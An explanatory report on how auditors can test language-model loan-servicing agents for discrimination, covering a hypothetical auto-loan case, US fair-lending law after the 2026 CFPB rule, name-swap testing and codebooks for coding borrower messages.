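# Auditing language model agents for disparate treatment in consumer financial servicing

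## What servicing agents do and where unequal treatment can enter

Loan servicing is the work that a lender or its contractor does to manage a loan after it is made. The servicer sends bills, answers questions, arranges hardship plans for borrowers who cannot pay, and collects overdue debts. A servicing agent is a language model system that does part of this work. It reads a borrower's file, drafts or sends messages, and may take actions such as offering a hardship plan. Auditors want to know whether these agents treat borrowers differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, national origin, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination.

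Someone who falls behind on a car loan may lose the car, but often has ways to avoid this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, describes several in *Worried about making your auto loan payments?*, including refinancing and a payment extension. Interest on a typical auto loan accrues daily, so an extension can substantially raise the total cost and leave extra payments at the end of the term. Borrowers can weigh this tradeoff only if they know about the option.

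Consumer Reports surveyed more than 4,000 Americans in 2025 for its *AI in Consumer Finance Landscape Analysis* (2026). Three in four worried at least a little that financial companies' use of AI might treat people unfairly, and only 8% thought current law protected them adequately.

### How much of the work agents now do

Automated servicing is older than language models. According to the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*, banks first served customers in branches, then added contact centers, and later moved many of the centers' functions to phone menus that route calls. A phone menu can read out a balance, but unlike a language model, it cannot compose a reply to someone who has lost a job. On December 2, 2026, the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* that AI was also starting to arrange payments under lenders' rules and help borrowers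 choose a hardship program.

Most public figures on adoption cover more than servicing agents. The Kaplan Group's *How AI Is Transforming Debt Collection*, a collection agency's digest of industry data, cites a survey by the credit bureau TransUnion in which the share of collection firms using AI or machine learning rose from 49% in 2023 to 73% in 2024 and 93% in 2025. The digest also reports that 7% of firms had no plans to deploy AI, so the 93% very probably includes firms that were still planning to. RMAI, a trade association for the receivables industry, reports that nearly 95% of organizations were "adopting or exploring" AI. Machine learning also includes scoring models that rank accounts by likelihood of repayment and send no messages to consumers.

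A narrower and more relevant figure comes from The Kaplan Group, which reports that virtual negotiators and similar self-service tools reached 64% of the industry in 2025, up 35 points in a year. These tools can set up payment plans and negotiate reduced settlements without an employee, though some may be little more than web forms with fixed choices. But Tim Collins, of the Association of Credit and Collection Professionals, said collectors were still slow to adopt large language models, according to Bush's article *AI debt collectors fare worse than humans*. The study behind the article's title found that bots got 9% less in repayments than humans did.

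Vendors' own numbers suggest that auto lending, at least, is past the trial stage. Salient says in *A Guide to AI Voice Agents in Consumer Lending* that it reaches roughly 20% of the US auto lending market and handles more than 500,000 automated interactions a day. A smaller company, Chaseit.ai, was heading toward 30,000 calls a day in March 2026, according to FF News' *Loan Servicing Enters the AI Agent Era* (2026). PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) reports that the software firm Tavant's mortgage platform supports more than 400,000 borrowers and diverts over 80% of routine servicing inquiries from staff. These are marketing figures, and an "interaction" can be as slight as a payment reminder. Even so, Colorado has responded by adopting AI rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing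 and Debt Collection* (2026).

What each agent may do without a person matters more to an auditor than the number of agents. *Carrington's $200B in servicing goes AI-native with Kastle deal* (Lee, 2026) reports that Carrington, a mortgage servicer, is putting Kastle's agents into its contact centers to work "either autonomously or as assistants to human personnel". An assistant drafts messages for an employee to edit and send, while an autonomous agent also makes decisions. The podcast Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) uses the term "agentic AI" for this second kind, meaning systems that act on their own, make decisions and deal directly with consumers. A servicer can also choose an arrangement between the two, in which the agent picks from a short menu of approved actions.

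An agent that only drafts messages can still disadvantage a borrower. If it leaves the hardship plan out of a message and a busy employee approves the draft, the borrower isn't told about the plan, and no log entry records a decision. Auditors therefore need to count omissions as well as actions, and where staff edit drafts, they need both the draft and the version sent. A servicer that buys its agent from a vendor needs these records too, because it remains responsible for the vendor's errors, as *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You* (Barilone, 2026) argues.

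### One late payment, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an auto-loan servicer uses an agent to write to 40,000 borrowers who are 30 to 60 days late. The outcome measured is whether each message mentions the servicer's hardship plan. One of the borrowers, Marisol Vega, is 38 days late on a loan with monthly payments of $460.

The agent starts by reading the file. Software combines the loan terms, payment history, contact details and past correspondence into one long text and passes it to the model with the servicer's instructions. The text doesn't state Vega's ethnicity, but like any ordinary file, it contains many cues. A cue is anything the agent can read that signals a protected attribute.

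| Cue | Where the agent finds it | What it can signal |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Account record, greeting line | Race, ethnicity, national origin, sex, sometimes religion |
| Address | Account record | Race or ethnicity, through the makeup of the neighborhood |
| Preferred language | Contact settings | National origin, ethnicity |
| Borrower's own wording | Emails, texts, call transcripts | Race through dialect, national origin through grammar, age, and whatever the borrower discloses |
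| Earlier staff notes | Free-text fields | Anything an employee heard or assumed, such as an accent |

Cues can affect a language model's drafts because the model produces text a word or so at a time, and the probability of each word depends on all the text before it. The customer's name at the top of the file can therefore have an effect even if no instruction refers to it. If the model's training text associated certain names or neighborhoods with unpaid debts, or with a colder way of writing to people, drafts can shift in that direction. Some agents may not shift at all, and only testing can show whether a particular agent does.

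Next the agent chooses whether to send a plain reminder, mention the hardship plan, ask for a call, pass the case to staff or wait. A servicer may fix eligibility for the plan in ordinary code and leave the agent to decide only whether to bring it up. Staff notes are probably the most troublesome cue at this point, because they look like evidence. One note in Vega's file reads "promised to pay twice, hard to understand on phone", which starts with payment but may end with a comment on an accent. An agent that took the whole note as a sign of unreliability could skip the plan and demand the full amount.

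Drafts for two borrowers may differ by only a sentence or two. One says that the servicer understands money may be tight and names the plan in the second line. The other gives the amount due, $920 now that a second payment is due, and warns of repossession. Both are accurate, but a borrower's name or address could affect which version the agent writes. Preferred language could also affect the draft. An agent writing in Spanish might produce a shorter message that keeps the demand for payment but omits the explanation of the plan.

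A second program, sometimes a second model, then checks the draft for wrong amounts, missing legal notices and threats. It checks one message at a time, and a message that omits the plan contains no error. It will not catch unequal treatment, which shows up only when someone compares thousands of messages. The check can also introduce unequal treatment. If the checking program handles Spanish badly and holds back more Spanish drafts for staff review, Vega's message goes out days late.

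When the agent sends a message, it chooses the hour and the channel. The borrower's address could affect that choice if the agent inferred from the neighborhood that the borrower ignores email, and sent a letter instead. If the letter takes a week to arrive, a borrower who is already 38 days behind accrues another week of interest.

Then Vega replies, "they cut my hours, I can no pay all this month." Her wording is now one of the cues. A sensible reader would see a request for help, but an agent could log a refusal to pay. Borrowers also volunteer information, such as a pregnancy, a pension or help from a mosque. The agent has to keep negotiating or hand the case to a person. In the December account by PYMNTS, staff review cases in which the borrower still cannot afford the terms. A rule that New York City proposed in October would require businesses to disclose automated customer service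 and let customers talk to a person instead, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). This right would help less if borrowers had to ask for a person and the agent missed the request more often in some people's English than in others'.

The agent saves a summary of each exchange with a borrower to the file and reads it in later months, so one misreading can affect the borrower for the life of the loan.

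### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Suppose the servicer runs Vega's file through the agent many times, changing only the name, to Emily Larson, in half the runs. The agent mentions the hardship plan to Larson nearly every time and to Vega about half the time. The name signals ethnicity, so an auditor testing for disparate treatment looks for this pattern. Whether a court would call it treatment "because of" ethnicity is a legal question.

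Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Suppose the servicer tells the agent to mention the plan only to borrowers who have registered for an online account. The agent applies the rule to everyone alike, but if older borrowers register less often, a smaller share of them will hear about the plan. That harm is unjustified unless the servicer has a good business reason for the restriction. This theory now has less support in federal credit law because the CFPB stated in an April 2026 rule, summarized in *12 CFR Part 1002*, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability.

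An agent can produce both at once. The registration rule and the sensitivity to names would each lower the share of older Hispanic borrowers who hear of the plan, and a simple comparison of rates could not show how much each contributed.

### Why the servicer does not know a borrower's race

Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers every aspect of a credit transaction, and the CFPB's list of those aspects includes "servicing and collection". The regulation also generally bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, so that they cannot easily act on that information. There are exceptions, including one that lets a creditor collect the data to test its own compliance, but the ordinary auto lender has no such record. Lenders do usually have a record of age, because credit applications routinely ask for a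 date of birth.

Mortgage lenders, by contrast, do collect this information. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, lenders above a certain size ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers to the government. Applicants may decline, but if they do so in person, the lender records its own judgment based on their appearance and surname. An auditor of a mortgage servicer may therefore be able to match messages to borrowers' self-reported race, if the application data stayed with the loan. The auditor of the hypothetical auto-loan servicer starts with no race data, even though the agent reads names and addresses, which can suggest a borrower's race.

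### Two routes for the audit

The first method tests the agent directly, so it doesn't need the missing data on borrowers' race. In a name-swap test, the auditor changes only the borrower's name or another cue in a file and runs the agent on each version many times, because the same file can yield different drafts on different runs. If the drafts include the plan more often under one set of names, beyond what chance would explain, the names caused the difference. Real records almost never support such a firm conclusion about cause.

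A name-swap test covers only the files and cues that the auditor thought to try. It cannot show how many of the 40,000 borrowers missed out, or what employees later did to the drafts. It also will not reveal the harm from the online-registration rule, because Vega and Larson have the same registration status in the test.

The other route is to analyze the messages that were sent. These reflect the combined effects of the agent, the checks, the translation delays, the staff edits and the servicer's own rules. They also show how many borrowers a disparity affects. If 70% of white borrowers and 62% of Hispanic borrowers received a message that mentioned the plan, and 8,000 of the borrowers were Hispanic, closing the gap would have meant telling 640 more of them. The auditor needs complete logs for this analysis, and at least some vendors expect to supply them. In the July PYMNTS article, an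 executive at Tavant foresees an auditor arriving and saying, "Show me that this is sound."

Records alone do not establish the cause, however. More of the Hispanic borrowers may have already used up their extensions, for example. A fair comparison requires similarly situated borrowers, who match on every factor that may lawfully affect how the servicer treats them, but no file records all of those factors. The auditor must also estimate race, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a borrower's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group.

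The name-swap test and the records can give different results without either being wrong. If the test finds no gap but the records show the eight-point gap, the difference may come from a neutral rule, the translation delays, the staff edits, a lawful difference between the groups, or a cue the test left unchanged. If the test finds a gap but the records show none, employees may be correcting the drafts before they go out, or errors in the race estimates may be hiding a real gap.

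## Which laws apply and what counts as disparate treatment

Before testing a servicing agent, an auditor needs to know which findings could amount to a violation. That depends on the type of loan, the borrower's state and, since July 2026, a federal rule that civil rights groups are challenging in court.

### Whether credit law covers servicing

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) bars creditors from discriminating against an applicant "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction", as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Regulation B defines a credit transaction as every aspect of an applicant's dealings with a creditor over an application or an existing loan, and its examples include "collection procedures" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). A message to someone who is 38 days late on a car loan falls within that definition.

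The CFPB also publishes official comments on the regulation in *§ 1002.4 General rules*. The comment on the basic ban on discrimination covers "treatment of delinquent or slow accounts". One of its examples of disparate treatment is a creditor that gives men more comprehensive information than similarly situated women. If the agent tells Emily Larson about the hardship plan but doesn't tell Marisol Vega, the case differs from that example only in that the attribute is ethnicity rather than sex and the borrowers are already late.

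The CFPB said in a May 2022 advisory opinion that the Act's protection of "applicants" covers borrowers who, like Vega, already have their loans. The law firm Cooley described the opinion in *CFPB Shores Up Legal Basis for Monitoring Loan Servicing Discrimination* (2022). An agency can easily withdraw an advisory opinion, so the regulation is stronger support for this reading. Its protections extend to people who have "requested or received" credit, and the CFPB kept those words when it amended the surrounding comment in 2026.

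Regulators have enforced the Act against servicing conduct too. In 2014 Synchrony Bank agreed to pay $169 million in remediation after excluding credit card customers from debt-relief offers if they preferred Spanish or had an address in Puerto Rico. The law firm Goodwin (2014) took the case as a warning to servicers of every kind of consumer credit. It noted that the CFPB imposed no civil penalty for the discrimination because the bank had promptly reported itself and begun repaying customers.

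The term "creditor" covers anyone who regularly extends, renews or continues credit, and any assignee of the original creditor who takes part in those decisions. A bank that services its own loans qualifies, but a contractor that only prints and mails letters may not. If a contractor's agent can grant payment extensions, a borrower has a good argument that the contractor is continuing credit and is therefore a creditor. The auditor should establish who makes credit decisions before deciding which companies the findings apply to.

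Many car dealers are subject to the Federal Reserve Board's version of Regulation B rather than the CFPB's, because Congress left the Board in charge of ECOA rules for them. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, publishes the two versions separately. The CFPB's 2026 amendments changed only the CFPB's version, so an auditor working for a dealer should find out which version applies.

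### The rule of April 22, 2026

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB adopted it as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The parts on disparate impact and on discouraging applicants matter more here than the part restricting special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, which has little to do with servicing.

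Since 1977, a sentence in Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", its name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB deleted that sentence and added one to the opposite effect. Under the new official comment, practices that are neutral on their face fall outside the Act unless a criterion works as a proxy for a protected attribute and someone "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that ground.

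Suppose a manager tells the agent not to mention the hardship plan to borrowers whose preferred language is Spanish. If the manager wants to keep Hispanic borrowers out of the plan, the exception applies. If the Spanish explanation of the plan isn't ready, the servicer would call the instruction neutral, and the dispute would be about the manager's motive. Synchrony's exclusion of Spanish speakers would raise the same dispute today. An auditor who finds such an instruction should look for the emails and meeting notes that explain it.

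The ban on discouragement is also narrower. It used to cover any statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying for credit. It now covers only words or images directed at applicants or prospective applicants, and only if the creditor knows or should know that the words or images would lead a reasonable person to expect a denial or worse terms because of a protected attribute. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging another.

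This provision is of little use in the auto-loan example, because leaving out the plan is not a statement, and telling Larson about it does not legally discourage Vega. The general ban on discrimination, which the CFPB did not change, fits better. Discouragement could still matter once a borrower replies. Telling a retired applicant not to bother applying is an official example of a prohibited statement. An agent that told a retired borrower not to bother applying for a loan modification would run a similar risk if a court treated the modification request as an application for credit.

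### The argument over disparate impact

The CFPB argues that ECOA does not cover disparate impact by comparing its wording with that of other civil rights statutes. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court explained that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of an action as well as the actor's intent, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race, and the main employment discrimination law forbids acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA has no comparable phrase. The Federal Reserve Board instead took the effects test from congressional committee reports, which the CFPB considers too weak to outweigh the text.

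Critics argue that the words "on the basis of" supply the missing reference to disparate impact. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) traces the phrase to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact. The association adds that Congress wrote "because" in other parts of the same section, so the different wording must mean something. The CFPB replies that the difference is probably a matter of grammar and that the Court in *Griggs* used both phrases without apparent distinction, which would make the choice of phrase weak evidence of what Congress meant.

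The critics have a stronger argument based on the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans. Like ECOA, that section bars discrimination "because of" race and lacks a phrase about effects, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only disparate treatment were illegal, and that ECOA has nothing similar. But it concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after passing the original section.

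Another dispute concerns ECOA's punitive damages provision, which directs courts to consider how far a creditor's violation was "intentional". Critics take this as a sign that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB reads the word as referring to degrees of intent, from purpose down to reckless disregard for the law. This reading is also relevant to agents that discriminate without anyone's knowledge.

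The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts have assumed it does without deciding. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. A borrower can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA, but must first persuade the judge that the statute covers such claims, contrary to the CFPB's reading.

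Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in the federal court for the District of Columbia in May 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, describes the complaint. The Alliance alleges that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate and its comment period too short, and that the acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

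The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second case in the federal court for Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced it for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. The center is therefore commenting on the rule as counsel for one side. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* indicates that the first challenge was still in progress when the second began. If either court vacates the rule, the effects test could return to Regulation B, and a servicer that stopped measuring the effects of neutral practices in July would have no figures for the months in between.

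### Whether a servicer may still estimate race

Several commenters who supported the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that creditors may still use proxy analysis, such as BISG, to check for discrimination. They pointed out that other federal laws and state laws still impose liability for disparate impact, so creditors need the estimates to comply.

The CFPB declined to give guidance on checking compliance with ECOA, writing that it would be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation. It also wrote that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to advise on other laws. It refused to say whether statistical gaps alone can prove disparate treatment, leaving that to the courts.

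The CFPB did not amend Regulation B to permit or prohibit proxy analysis, and it kept the provisions that encourage creditors to test themselves. But elsewhere in the rule it complains that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes creditors to study race and then change their policies to balance the results. An auditor can limit the risk by using estimates of race or ethnicity only to measure what happened. If the servicer fed the estimates back into the agent and told it to mention the plan more often to borrowers who are probably Hispanic, the servicer would be choosing whom to inform by estimated ethnicity, which would itself be disparate treatment.

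### Laws that the rule does not change

For home loans, the Fair Housing Act still allows claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and loans that use one as collateral, such as home equity lines. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. Repeal would remove HUD's instructions on how to prove disparate impact, but HUD cannot eliminate the claim itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the statute allows it. An auditor of mortgage servicing should check the proposal's status, because it affects what HUD will investigate.

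The Fair Housing Act's protected attributes include disability and family status but not age, so differences in mortgage messages based on a borrower's age have to be addressed under ECOA and state law. The Act's section on lending covers making a loan available and the loan's "terms or conditions". A hardship plan changes those terms, but a reminder that only sounds colder is harder to fit under that section.

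Two older federal civil rights laws also prohibit some of the same discrimination when it is based on race. Section 1981 guarantees everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts, including the right to modify them and enjoy their benefits, so it applies to an auto loan. Section 1982 guarantees everyone the same property rights. Both require proof of intentional discrimination, and neither covers sex or age. In *Comcast* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a Section 1981 plaintiff must show that the outcome would have been different but for race, which a name-swap test is well suited to examine.

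State law matters most to the auto-loan servicer, since the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover car loans. NCLC finds credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi and singles out those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as strong. The CFPB's reading of ECOA does not bind a state court interpreting its own state's statute. New York's financial regulator has reminded creditors in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate the state's fair lending law. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules in December 2025 on how disparate impact works under the state's Law Against Discrimination.

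In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact, and that one input, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The case concerned lending decisions rather than servicing, but the state treated the lack of testing as a failing in itself, and a servicer that has never tested its agent has the same failing.

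Colorado regulates the use of AI more directly. Its new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 1, 2027, so an agent that writes to Colorado borrowers needs a separate check against that law and the state's AI rules for servicing.

These statutes protect different attributes, and some may cover the decision to grant credit more clearly than the collection of a late payment. A servicer with 40,000 late borrowers probably has some in most states. The auditor should count them by state before testing starts and ask counsel which statutes cover collection. If 6,000 of them live in states that recognize disparate impact in auto lending, a neutral rule that harms older or Hispanic borrowers is a legal problem for the servicer in those states, even if the CFPB's reading of ECOA is correct.

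### How people prove disparate treatment

The simplest evidence of disparate treatment is overt evidence, where a creditor announces a discriminatory rule or writes it down. For a servicing agent, it is most likely to appear in the standing instructions, the settings that decide which borrowers get which template, and the notes employees wrote when setting up the agent. The instruction "Do not offer extensions to customers over 70" would be overt evidence even if its author meant well.

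Some models also write out their reasoning before they draft a message. If one of those passages linked Vega's surname to a risk of default, a lawyer would use it as evidence. The CFPB cites an appeals court's decision that remarks can be direct evidence if they show a decision-maker leaning toward illegal criteria, even if they don't amount to a confession. It isn't clear that a model's text deserves the same weight, because the reasoning a model writes down can differ from what produced its answer. An auditor should therefore treat such a passage as a lead and test it.

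More commonly, the borrower's lawyer relies on comparison, finding similarly situated borrowers outside the protected group who received better treatment. The servicer then has to give a legitimate reason for the difference, and the lawyer can try to show that this reason is a pretext. Suppose the servicer says the agent did not tell Vega about the plan because she had broken two promises to pay. That reason is legitimate, but it fails if the lawyer finds in the logs that the agent offered the plan to dozens of white borrowers who had also broken two promises.

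A name-swap test produces an unusually clean comparison, but its weakness as evidence is that its borrowers are fictional. The lawyer still has to connect the test to a message that a real borrower received, which means showing that the servicer was using the same model and instructions when it sent that message.

Courts can infer discrimination from evidence that makes it the most likely explanation without stating it, such as statistics, suspicious timing, an explanation that keeps changing, or an employee's remark. They sometimes accept fairly little at the start of a case. The law firm Riker Danzig's *California Federal Court Denies Motion to Dismiss ECOA Complaint* describes a case in which a servicer's employee had told borrowers that they "would never be approved for a modification", and the servicer never gave a reason for its denials. The court held that a loan modification counts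 as a credit application and that the remark could plausibly point to race, so it let the ECOA claim go forward. A claim that survives this stage can still fail, but it moves to discovery, in which the borrowers' lawyers can demand the servicer's records.

### When nobody intended the difference

In the name-swap example, the agent mentioned the hardship plan to Larson nearly every time and to Vega about half the time. If nobody at the servicer wanted this or knew about it, Vega's lawyer would need to show four things to prove disparate treatment: that the messages are the servicer's own acts, that Vega fared worse, that ethnicity was the reason, and that the law does not require anyone to have meant it.

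The servicer will struggle to deny responsibility for the agent's messages because it chose the agent, wrote the instructions and sent the text under its own name. A fair written policy won't help much if the agent departs from it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, a creditor's "procedures" for credit applications include its actual practices as well as its stated ones, and the same reasoning seems to apply to servicing.

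Worse treatment is also easy to show here. Regulation B defines discriminating against an applicant as treating that person "less favorably than other applicants", and someone who isn't told about a plan that could save the car is treated less favorably than someone who is. Worse treatment would be harder to show if both messages named the plan and one was only curt.

Whether ethnicity was the reason is more open to dispute, because the agent read a name, not an ethnicity. The servicer could argue that "Vega" affected the draft for some other reason, such as being rarer than "Larson" in the model's training text. One pair of names cannot rule that out, but dozens can if Hispanic names as a group lower the rate and equally rare names from other groups do not. The remaining explanation would then be the ethnicity the names suggest. In *Bostock* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court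 said the usual test of causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which is what a name-swap test does.

It also doesn't matter much if the agent guesses a borrower's ethnicity wrong. Suppose Marisol Vega were a white woman who took her husband's surname. The CFPB's comments extend the protection to the characteristics of people a borrower associates with, so treating her worse because of her husband's ethnicity is also illegal.

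The remaining issue is intent, and parts of the regulation support each side. Vega's lawyer would start with the comment on the general rule in CFPB guidance, under which disparate treatment is illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". The CFPB left this comment unchanged when it rewrote others in April 2026. The lawyer would add that courts have long distinguished intent from ill will. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court found that an employer had discriminated by barring fertile women from jobs involving lead, although its stated aim was to protect their future children. It was enough that the policy sorted people by sex. An agent that writes differently to people with Hispanic names is also sorting people, even if no one can find a written rule.

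The servicer can respond with a serious argument that an unnoticed sensitivity to names is a side effect of a neutral tool. That would make it a disparate impact, which the CFPB no longer recognizes under ECOA. The employer in *Johnson Controls* knew what its policy was. The comment about conscious intent predates language models and was presumably written for cases like a loan officer with an unrecognized bias. Such an officer still has a mind, but the law has never attributed one to software. The only people involved here wrote neutral instructions, and the new comment exempts neutral practices unless someone intends them to work as proxies. The CFPB's own argument about punitive damages also suggests that it regards every ECOA violation as intentional to some degree.

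Much depends on whether the practice in question is the instruction or the agent's conduct. The instruction to mention the plan where appropriate is neutral, but the agent's conduct is not, because it treats otherwise identical files differently when the name changes. An ordinary neutral practice, such as requiring an online account, applies the same test to everybody. Vega's lawyer therefore seems to have the better argument, since the general rule concerns how a creditor treats applicants and the official examples describe conduct without mentioning motive. But a judge who accepts the CFPB's view that ECOA is about the mindset of actors could easily rule for the servicer, so an auditor should report the finding as possible disparate treatment rather than as an established violation.

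The servicer's position gets much weaker once it knows its agent treats borrowers differently. If the auditor delivers name-swap results showing the gap in March and the servicer is still running the same agent in September, it can no longer describe the gap as an accident. In discussing punitive damages, the CFPB calls reckless disregard for the law "a form of intentional behavior" and cites a dictionary that defines disregard as conscious indifference to consequences. An audit report that nobody acted on is good evidence of that indifference. ECOA allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, on top of the borrower's actual losses.

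Knowledge is still not quite the same as purpose. In *Feeney* (1979), a case about a state hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that unconstitutional discrimination means acting because of a harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A servicer that kept the agent because replacing it was expensive would cite that case. But the case helps the servicer less than it first appears to, because the veterans' preference applied the same criterion to men and women, while the agent in the example reacts to the name itself.

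Under Regulation B, a company can be liable as a creditor for someone else's violation only if it knew of the violation, or had reasonable notice of it, before becoming involved in the transaction. An investor that reads the March report and then buys the loans has had notice.

Not testing is risky, though some lawyers may conclude that it is safer. The comment on conscious intent does not protect a servicer that didn't test, state disparate-impact claims do not depend on knowledge, and a plaintiff who obtains the agent in discovery can run the same name-swap test.

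The table sets out which claims are open for each type of loan while the CFPB's rule remains in force.

| Loan type | Law | Theory available |
|---|---|---|
| Auto, credit card, personal or student loan | ECOA and Regulation B | Disparate treatment. Disparate impact only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Auto, credit card, personal or student loan | Section 1981 | Intentional discrimination by race |
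| Auto, credit card, personal or student loan | State credit discrimination laws | Disparate treatment. Disparate impact in states that recognize it |
| Mortgage or home equity loan | ECOA and Regulation B | Disparate treatment. Disparate impact only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Mortgage or home equity loan | Fair Housing Act | Disparate treatment and disparate impact, but not for age |
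| Mortgage or home equity loan | Sections 1981 and 1982 | Intentional discrimination by race |
| Mortgage or home equity loan | State fair housing and credit laws | Disparate treatment. Disparate impact in states that recognize it |

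## Turning borrower messages into outcomes that can be compared

A loan decision is a yes or a no, so an auditor can compare approval rates by counting. A servicing agent writes paragraphs, so someone has to reduce each message to a few recorded facts before an auditor can show that borrowers like Vega fared worse than borrowers like Larson. This step is called coding, and the written rules for it are a codebook. Coding mistakes can hide a real gap in how the agent treats borrowers or create a false one.

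### A codebook in three tiers

A workable codebook for late-payment messages covers substance (what the borrower learns), manner (wording and tone) and process (what happens around the message).

| Tier | Outcome | What the coder records |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Hardship plan mentioned | Yes, if a borrower could learn from the message that the plan exists |
| Substance | Fee waiver offered | Yes or no, and the amount |
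| Substance | Accuracy | Whether amounts, dates and plan terms match the account |
| Substance | Deadline given | Yes, if there is a date by which the borrower must act |
| Manner | Threat | Any warning of repossession, credit reporting or a lawsuit |
| Manner | Warmth | A score from 1 to 5, with a sample message for each point |
| Manner | Reading level | School grade, from a formula made for that language |
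| Manner | Length | Word count |
| Process | Delay | Days from the missed payment to the message |
| Process | Number of contacts | Messages and calls in 30 days |
| Process | Transfer to a person | Whether the borrower reached an employee, and how soon |

Substance should come first because a borrower who never hears of the plan can't ask for it, however kind the message is. It is also clear which borrower is worse off when messages differ in substance. Almost any late borrower is better off knowing about the plan, but a short message may be curt or just easy to follow, and three calls in a week may be help or harassment.

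Averaging the outcomes into one quality score would be a mistake. If the agent wrote more warmly to Hispanic borrowers but told fewer of them about the plan, the average could show no difference.

An auditor who sees the results before choosing among eleven outcomes can usually find one that shows a gap, or one that doesn't. The auditor should therefore name a primary outcome in a dated document before comparing any groups. For the auto-loan servicer, the primary outcome is whether the message mentions the hardship plan. The document should also define how to count borderline cases. For example, "Call us to discuss your options" counts as a no because it doesn't reveal that a plan exists. The document should specify which message counts if a borrower gets several, such as the first after day 30, as well as the groups to compare and the smallest gap that would matter. The auditor can test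 these definitions on a few hundred older messages from outside the audit.

### Rules, people and model judges

The simplest coding method is a fixed rule, such as a search for "hardship plan" or "extension". Rules are easy to apply, produce the same result every time and suit the process outcomes, which come straight from the logs. But such a search misses "we can move two payments to the end of your loan" and wrongly counts "you have used up your extensions". A search that lists only English phrases would also miss every mention in Spanish, and those misses would mostly affect one group.

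Human raters handle paraphrases well, but one person coding 40,000 messages at a minute each would need almost 670 hours. Auditors therefore often use a model judge, a language model that reads each message and answers the codebook's questions.

Recent model judges answer yes-or-no questions well, but not reliably enough to go unchecked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on whether pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. Accuracy also varies by question, so an auditor should check the judge separately on each outcome in the codebook. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), a model judge's scores for statistical reports were on average within 0.05 of human scores, but on how well the reports described the limits of their data, the model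 gave 0.75 and people gave 0.94.

The choice of judge can determine the result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to label text for 2,361 social science hypotheses, then compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Where the human labels showed no difference between groups, some combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant difference in 94.4% of cases. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but an auditor could still pick a judge that gives the result they want. The dated document should therefore also fix the judge's version, instructions and settings.

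### How a name can sway the judge

A borrower's name may influence a model judge that reads "Dear Ms. Vega" and then decides whether a vague sentence about "other arrangements" counts as a mention. If the name makes the judge more likely to answer no, the audit will show a gap that the agent did not produce, and if it makes a yes more likely, the audit may miss a real gap.

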